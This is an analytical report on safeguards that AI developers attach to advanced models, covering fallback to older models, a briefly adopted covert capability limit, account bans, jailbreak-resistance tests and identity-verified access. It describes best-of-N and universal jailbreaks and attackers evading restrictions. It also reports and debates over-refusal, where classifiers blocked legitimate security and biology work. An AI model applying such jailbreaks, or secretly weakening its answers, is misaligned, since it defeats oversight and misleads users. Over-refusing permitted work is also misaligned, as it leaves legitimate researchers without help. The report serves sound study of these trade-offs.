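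The strongest model had almost no advantage in finding flaws but a large one in exploiting them. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws but kept blocking exploit development. Its main reason was that searching source code tends to help defenders, who usually have the code, while attackers more often have to search compiled programs. The results also suggest that letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws would give attackers little they couldn't get from Opus 5.

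Changes in who used Fable 5 may also have affected the rates. At launch, Anthropic included it in paid subscriptions at no extra cost. After the July relaunch, the company planned to let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then charge them through usage credits. People who pay for each use are probably more likely to be running large programming jobs than asking medical questions. That alone could have lowered the share of biology fallbacks and raised the share of cybersecurity ones. Some biologists had probably also stopped asking the model about their field.

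Commercial pressure is harder to measure, but there are clear signs of it. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) said the September changes addressed a major criticism from developers. Anthropic presented the new safeguards, along with lower costs and new privacy options, as a response to customer feedback.

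Commercial pressure probably also contributed to the strict launch, since the broad biology filter let Anthropic avoid a delay of weeks or months. A company under less pressure to release might have waited and launched with fewer false alarms. The delay would have been worse for most people than having Fable 5 with biology blocked, but biologists would have lost little, since they couldn't use it for their work.

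A reported jailbreak and government pressure prompted the July tightening, and a better classifier allowed the August loosening. The model was the same throughout, so capability can't explain either change.

### Lasting strictness or a strict launch?

One possible reading of this record is that safeguards become stricter as models become more capable, and stay strict. If so, requests blocked at launch should stay blocked, and each stronger model should block more than the last. Another possible reading is that developers launch new models with broad filters and loosen them as they learn which requests are harmless.

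The record for everyday questions mostly supports the second reading. Anthropic predicted at launch that fallbacks on harmless requests would decline, and both biology and cybersecurity fallbacks had fallen substantially within three months. Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5 but blocked less defensive security work. Anthropic had similarly reported a year earlier that false positives from its weapons classifiers halved between the releases of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The July tightening shows that the decline isn't steady, and one new jailbreak could reverse part of it.

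For professional dual-use work, the first reading fits better. Fable 5's safeguards diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design in June, and still did after the August update. Fable 5.1 kept those restrictions in September and also diverted requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Better classifiers didn't help these users because Anthropic had chosen to block their requests. The main exception is searching for flaws in source code, where Anthropic changed the rule.

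This evidence covers only a few months at one company, Anthropic, which made most of the measurements itself. OpenAI's launches suggest the same pattern. OpenAI promised to refine its filters for GPT-5.3-Codex and said Astra initially caused more friction than it ultimately intended. But a promise to loosen safeguards is weaker evidence than a measured drop in blocks.

The restrictions on professional work have also spread to Anthropic's less powerful models, including Opus 5.5, which redirects toxicology questions to Opus 5. A toxicologist without verified access who upgrades from Opus 5 therefore gets a better model for email and programming, but still gets Opus 5 for toxicology.

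## What happens to a flagged request and to the account behind it?

When a safeguard flags a request, the user may get a refusal, an incomplete answer, an answer from a weaker model or a long wait. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 also gave some users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. If an account keeps setting off the safeguards, the developer can suspend or ban it.

These responses differ in how much they burden a harmless user and in what they reveal to an attacker who tries one version of a request after another to see what gets through.

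| Response | What the user sees | What a prober learns | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A notice instead of an answer | That this wording fails, and sometimes which classifier caught it | The whole answer |
| Partial answer | An answer without the dangerous details | Which details the model withholds | The missing part, which may be the part the user needed |
| Visible fallback | An answer labelled with an older model's name | As much as from a refusal | The difference in quality between the models, often for the rest of the conversation |
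| Hidden weakening | An ordinary-looking answer | Very little, unless they can check the answer's quality | A worse answer that the user has no reason to distrust |
| Delay | A pause, then an answer or a notice | Whether the request passed the check | Time, or the whole answer if the check fails |
| Account action | A warning, an error or a locked account | That the developer has noticed them, but not always why | All use of the model, including unrelated work |

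### Partial answers and delays

OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to answer or refuse based mainly on the request. OpenAI now trains the model to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. Someone who asks about a software flaw might get an explanation of how it works and how to fix it, but no working exploit. This is better than a refusal for most people, though not for a penetration tester who needs the exploit. An attacker can try to collect the missing details through other questions that each look innocent.

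Users can sometimes get a partial answer by asking for one. If an answer doesn't appear, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to narrow the request. For security work, for example, it suggests aiming for a defensive result and leaving out exploit details they don't need.

The same help page attributes the delays to an extra automated check that ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API (through which other companies' software uses the models) may run before showing an answer. An answer that passes the check appears late, and one that fails may not appear at all. OpenAI tells users that seeing the notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

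In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes delaying answers as a first, milder step against an API user who may be violating its policies. Normally the answer appears word by word as the model writes it. With the delay, OpenAI withholds the whole answer until a check is finished, so the user doesn't see the beginning of a dangerous answer if the request fails.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

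When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, its classifiers blocked flagged API requests. Anthropic suggested that developers write their own code to retry with the older Sonnet 4. It also warned that encoded text could set off the filter, including git commit hashes, which are strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program and are common in everyday programming.

With Fable 5, Anthropic built the retry into its own apps. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Users who switch back to Fable after a fallback may soon trigger another one, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, including the original request.

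API customers get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the system reports a refused request as successful, with "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. It usually also gives a category, such as cybersecurity, biology or frontier AI development. Software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, so a company could send its customers empty answers without knowing it.

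A developer who turns fallback on can accept Anthropic's recommended model or name up to three from an approved list. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 as the only option. If a classifier stops an answer while it is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from the text already shown. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal.

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the older model for about an hour. This avoids repeatedly trying a model that would probably refuse again. But a single false alarm can leave the older model handling an hour of questions that the stronger model would have answered. No model declined these later requests, so they don't carry the usual fallback marker, and a developer who counts markers will underestimate how many requests the older model handled.

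A request blocked as an attempt to extract a model's reasoning gets no fallback. A developer can trigger this block by accident by asking for answers in a fixed format that includes a field called "reasoning". The developer then has to change the prompt, because retrying on another model isn't the recommended fix.

### Who pays for a refusal

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers refused before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for such refusals in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, but not in cybersecurity. It said the charge was meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that these three categories had the fewest false positives.

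At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refusal in a 100,000-token conversation would cost about $1 if the system had to reprocess the whole conversation. An attacker who tried 1,000 variations would pay about $1,000. A scientist with one blocked request would pay about $1 for the refusal, then pay again for the older model's answer.

Anthropic's justification also depends on how it defines a false positive. It doesn't count intended blocks of dual-use requests as mistakes, so the biology classifier can have a low false-positive rate even if many legitimate biologists pay for refused requests. Anthropic's developer documentation refers to low *volumes* of false positives, while its help pages refer to low *rates*. These claims differ because a category that few people ask about could have a low volume of false positives but a high rate.

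### OpenAI's rerouting, and reports of mistakes

In early 2026, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 before it had finished building the notices that tell users they have been rerouted. It had put a message in a test version of its command-line tool and promised one for its other products within days. Until then, most users could find out about the rerouting only by reading technical logs.

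In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber described working with GPT-5.3-Codex on 12 February when it suddenly became slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written the answer. This happened again later, even after the subscriber had verified their identity.

In usefulposter's Hacker News thread, another commenter blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed. OpenAI staff, quoted in the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, said they planned to add notices to all Codex products. These accounts are anecdotal, but they show that a fallback can be hidden from users in practice even when it is visible in principle.

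Fable 5 users had a similar problem in Cursor, a code editor made by another company. A customer who asked in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back* was told that Cursor had no separate indicator. Anthropic can label the answer, but the user sees the label only if the other company's software displays it.

Repeated flags can extend the rerouting to everything an account sends. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that users who don't want to get verified can wait for the restriction to end. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial reports of false positives on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July. The flagged work included routine system administration and maintenance of users' own code. One user complained that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work.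 These reports can't be used to estimate the overall rate of false positives, but several involved interruptions to whole projects rather than single lost answers.

### Fallback and benchmark scores

Fallbacks also affect the scores people use to choose a model. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and command-line work. Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 84.3 percent. In 20.9 percent of its attempts, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

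If Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the attempts without a fallback, it must have scored about 70 percent on the rest. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on the whole test, so the interrupted tasks were probably harder than average, or changing models halfway through lowered the scores. Either way, the safeguards removed most of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on this test.

The safeguards made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro, which uses ordinary programming problems. Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 80 percent. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which asks the model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. The cybersecurity classifiers block that task. The Mythos scores are therefore a good guide to how Fable handles everyday code but a misleading one for work that resembles hacking.

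### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5's system card included a different kind of safeguard. When asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, the model would give weaker help without saying so. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the card's original text, which listed ways Anthropic could do this, including altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or adjusting a small part of its weights.

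Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. It argued that the safeguard would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break that ban, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Roughly 30 percent of those organisations' traffic would have been affected if they used Fable 5 about as much as other customers did, or about 3 percent if they used it ten times as much.

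Protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

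Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests in biology and cybersecurity already did.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The developer can aim a safeguard more narrowly if users can't see it. Anthropic had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

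Visible blocks help an attacker find wording that gets through, so the developer needs a wider safety margin than it would if the blocks were hidden. For this reason, Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives.

But a false positive does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher who sees a fallback can use another model, report the mistake or check the answer more carefully. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it and can't report the mistake, so Anthropic loses the complaints it would need to correct the classifier. Outsiders also can't check its claim that mistakes are rare. Even people whose answers were never weakened have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was secretly weakened, and the 0.03 percent figure leaves out this harm.

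Secrecy may not have protected the safeguard for long either. Anthropic had described it publicly, and a well-funded AI company could compare Fable 5's answters with those of other models or test whether its code worked. Early prototypes of the safeguard also caused Mythos 5 to fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show apparent signs of distress. Anthropic found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

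By September, frontier AI development was among the three categories in which Anthropic reported the fewest false positives. So a visible safeguard could apparently become precise too, and the main advantage of hiding it was speed. Anthropic might reasonably have launched with a broader visible filter and narrowed it later, as it did in biology.

The visible version still restricts the same kind of work, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. The case for keeping it depends on whether slowing other AI developers reduces risk, and people disagree about that more than they do about withholding help with a biological weapon.

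### Keeping records to find slower attacks

A classifier that judges each request separately will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a request until one succeeds. If each variation had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 400 would succeed is about 87 percent. Each failed attempt might look like a harmless user's mistake, but 400 together would be easy to recognise as an attack.

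To find such patterns, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, which include the Fable models, for 30 days. This affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. It changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose data the company already kept.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained data. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in some circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic also planned to use the data to identify false positives, which could eventually reduce wrongful blocks.

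According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company watches ordinary API customers for suspicious patterns and may suspend their access. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. This is presumably because it can't examine their conversations later. A hospital that insists on zero data retention may therefore have more requests blocked than a company that lets OpenAI keep its data.

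For some customers, Anthropic's data retention rule was a much bigger obstacle than an occasional refusal, because it kept them from using the models at all. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them.

Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced an alternative. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop weapons, and sends its findings to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything. The company worked on the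 design with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available in the autumn.

The Stack reported that OpenAI had presented similar technology the day before an Anthropic employee appeared to confirm his company's plans. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* calls OpenAI's version Private Safety Processing.

Customer-held records should work well when an outsider steals a bank's password or an employee misuses its account, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. They would work badly if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

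Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. So it was willing to go without the 30-day records temporarily, at least for customers it trusted, even though it had introduced them as a condition of releasing the models responsibly.

### Suspensions and bans

OpenAI applies extra cybersecurity checks to the use of API models whose capability it rates High or Critical. The same behaviour could therefore lead it to suspend a customer's access to a strong model without affecting their use of a weak one. A suspension normally lasts seven days, but customers can contact support to get access back sooner.

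If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also block an individual user of another company's app and, according to its documentation, currently has no way to unblock them.

OpenAI can block one user of an app only if the developer attaches an anonymous code, called a safety identifier, to each user's requests. Under the cybersecurity checks, an organisation that doesn't send these codes may lose all access because of suspicious traffic. A small company's product could stop working for all 10,000 customers because of one customer's requests, even if they were security homework that a classifier wrongly flagged.

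OpenAI warned in a June 2026 help page that reporting a wrongly blocked answer would not immediately remove checks on the user's account. The user might have to contact support or apply for verified access.

Anthropic also warns users and bans accounts. It lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and accounts created in unsupported countries as grounds for a ban. Banned users can log in to appeal and can usually still export their data. Anthropic can also put an organisation's account on hold because of unusual activity, which locks out members who have done nothing wrong.

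Anthropic also considers an account's history when it decides whether to block a request. On its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Two people could therefore send the same question to the same model and get different results.

### What the ban counts show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its January 2026 and August 2025 editions, and an earlier report, *Platform Security* (2025).

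| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The reversal rate roughly tripled in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it handled appeals more generously. The total number of mistaken bans is also uncertain, because only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed. It may well be above the 42,000 bans that were reversed, since some wrongly banned users will have given up without appealing. Applying the 11 percent reversal rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but this is probably far too high because people who created accounts in bulk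 for fraud have little reason to appeal.

These figures can't be tied to capability thresholds, because Anthropic doesn't break bans down by reason or by model. A ban on a teenager's fake account in an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for trying to make a weapon. The timing doesn't suggest a link either. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and banned fewer accounts in that half-year than in the one before. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 and was unavailable for much of the rest of the month, so it can explain very little of the jump to 11.4 million. To show how many people lose their accounts because of capability-based safeguards, Anthropic would have to publish how many bans followed biology or cybersecurity flags and how many of those it later reversed.

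## How much misuse do the safeguards prevent?

Nobody has measured how many attacks the safeguards have prevented. Tests show that the best safeguards make a model much harder to misuse, although expert testers have often found a way past them given enough time. It is much less clear how much this reduces harm, because the tests don't show how much the model would have helped a real attacker, or whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

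### How well the safeguards resist attack

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers 86 percent of the prompts worked, compared with 4.4 percent with them. But an attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance, 16 attempts would give about even odds of success. Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that catches one version of a request will probably catch similar ones, so researchers also measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak.

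In the first such test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak the prototype that refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In the public contest of February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on a later system. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in one important way, because an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

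Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend more than 1,700 hours attacking the final 2026 version, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This version refused only 0.05 percent of traffic, so Anthropic got stronger protection without more refusals. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

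Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's abilities less.

Anthropic's external bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use one widely.

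The safeguards on OpenAI's models did worse in tests in the months before Astra. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

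Safeguards are generally getting stronger. Computer Weekly reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies attributed such gains to the work developers put in. A model's capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. But attackers' tools are improving too, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

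### The suspension of Fable 5

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

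The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work than the old one. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the model's return, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the acknowledgment, but neither gave a figure, so the size of the increase is unknown.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the misuse the classifier prevented did not by itself justify the extra interruptions for programmers. The classifier was meant to make Fable 5 withhold an exploit demonstration that every model Anthropic tested could produce, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It did help bring Fable 5 back, which mattered a great deal to users, who had lost the model completely for almost three weeks. The "over 99 percent" figure covers only one technique, so it can't show how well the safeguards resist new ones.

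Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, however easy it is to use, so the Amazon method would presumably have scored 0 or close to it. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. It would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

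### Why resistance is not the same as prevented harm

The harm that safeguards prevent in a year can be written roughly as

*N* × *b* × (1 − *s*) × *u* × *D*

where *N* is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack, *b* is the share of them the safeguards stop, and *s* is the share of those stopped who get equally good help elsewhere. *u* is how much the model's help would have raised an attacker's chance of success, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack.

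Jailbreak tests provide evidence only about how often the safeguards stop attackers. Suppose they stop 95 percent. If none of those attackers can find a substitute for the model, the safeguards prevent 95 percent of the harm the model would have added. If 80 percent of them can find one, the safeguards prevent 19 percent. The true figure may be lower, because the attackers who get through are likely to be the most skilled and persistent, and also the most likely to carry out an attack.

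Prevented attacks leave little evidence. A log records that the system blocked a request, but not whether the sender would have gone on to hurt anyone. For very rare disasters, even the outcome is weak evidence of whether safeguards work. If safeguards cut the chance of a biological attack from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, the chance of five years without an attack would rise only from about 90 percent to 95 percent.

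Developers sometimes catch apparent attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that five cases involved biology. The users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

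These cases show that some people worked hard to evade the safeguards, but they don't show that those people were building weapons. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes that vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and that Anthropic erred on the side of caution. Some of the five may therefore have been legitimate scientists who broke Anthropic's rules on location.

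### How much help the models give

The largest laboratory trial found that AI models gave novices little help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models without safety classifiers. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of the group with models and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

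The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. People with models got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that range would mean that models made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

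On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Most of this work used models from before mid-2025, long before Fable 5's much broader filters, but it suggests that the narrower safeguards of the time did little to slow down curious novices.

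One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in the trial's transcripts and notebooks, which is that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, so as many as 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show more uplift.

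A trial with novices also doesn't reveal much about trained scientists. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that LLMs' help to experts matters more and will come first. Anthropic had a similar reason for broadening its biology filter in June because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers. There is still no public trial of that kind of uplift as large as the one with novices.

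A large uplift in the laboratory may raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would still be very serious.

### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

The best evidence on whether people can switch to models with weaker safeguards is about hacking. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a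 few tasks, and the testers asked again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Attackers who wanted the most advanced abilities had no equally good substitute for the leading models that summer. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. But it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 flaws, while the leading models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

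In hacking, blocking ordinary tasks may prevent very little misuse, while blocking advanced exploit development can keep that ability from most attackers for some months, giving defenders time to find and fix flaws. This protection ends as open models catch up, so developers should keep checking whether each restriction still withholds anything that attackers can't get from open models. UK AISI warned against applying its results to other fields, and the results don't show how easily an attacker could replace a closed model in biology.

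### The case for blocking broadly

A pandemic would be so destructive that even a tiny reduction in its probability could justify wrongly blocking many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's biology safeguards wrongly block 100 million requests a year and each block wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, for a total of $100 million. If a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, the safeguards are worth that cost as long as they reduce the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 100,000.

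Blocking only obvious weapons questions may not achieve that reduction, because capable attackers avoid asking them. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability" about their research. A filter has to cover some legitimate-looking research to stop them.

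Waiting for proof of uplift is also risky. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* points out that rigorous long-term trials don't fit commercial release schedules, and argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, but its results didn't appear until the following February. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience isn't a reliable barrier either, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

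This case assumes that the models give real uplift, that attackers can't easily replace them, and that a wrongful block does little harm. A fallback to a good older model makes the last assumption reasonable for most people, but not for a scientist whose project depends on the stronger model.

### The case that it mostly burdens legitimate users

The same calculation with different numbers can give the opposite result. Suppose the yearly chance that someone uses AI to cause such a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, and that one company's safeguards reduce it by 5 percent after accounting for jailbreaks and substitutes. The chance then falls by 1 in 200,000, half the reduction needed to break even. Nobody knows either number well enough to say which version is closer to the truth.

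Each block may also cost far more than a dollar. Vaccine researchers and security teams reduce the dangers the safeguards target, so slowing them down can increase harm. In this view, a broad filter mainly stops people who weren't trying to get past it, because an attacker can spend hours on a jailbreak or switch to an open model, while a hospital's security team may be limited to the models its employer allows.

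This argument depends on good substitutes, low uplift, and other ways of catching attackers, such as monitoring and bans. It is strongest for the July classifier, which blocked something every model Anthropic tested could do, and for elementary biology questions, which Anthropic stopped blocking in August after deciding they were safe to answer. It is much weaker for advanced exploit development, where the open models lagged far behind. The evidence is inconclusive for professional virology, where both the potential damage and the loss to legitimate researchers are greatest. The trials so far have tested novices using models that are now more than a year old.

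## Who loses access, and does identity verification restore it?

Safeguards on advanced models affect most users very little. They mainly restrict people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers, virologists and drug designers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some of these people verified access, meaning looser safeguards once the company has checked their identity and purpose. In cybersecurity, this can restore much of the lost access, though established organisations get verified access more easily than small ones. Anthropic's programme for biologists is newer, and the company has disclosed less about it.

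### Who gets blocked

At launch, Fable 5's broad biology filter affected patients, teachers, students and clinicians. Most of them didn't need verified access, because Anthropic designed the August update to let far more everyday health, classroom and clinical questions through.

Research biologists still lose a lot. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, and found strong drug candidates for nine of their 14 target proteins. The tenfold figure may be generous. A scientist elsewhere who brought similar work to Fable 5 in August got an answer from Opus 5 instead.

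Security workers also report blocks on routine questions. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change. This is one person's account. Attackers do abuse such scripts, so the classifier may have reacted to a real resemblance to an attack.

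AI safety researchers can run into several filters. Studying jailbreaks involves writing them, and a study of how training changes a model's behaviour may look like frontier AI development, which Anthropic also filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens only cyber safeguards, and its other programme, which is for life scientists, were not designed for this kind of research.

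### What the refusal tests found

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI models completed advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with the automated filters removed for verified defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent.

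Removing the filters barely helped because the model itself still refused. Verifying a penetration tester's identity may therefore not get the tester an answer unless the company also provides a model trained for the work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier attempt at such a model, completed only 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing.

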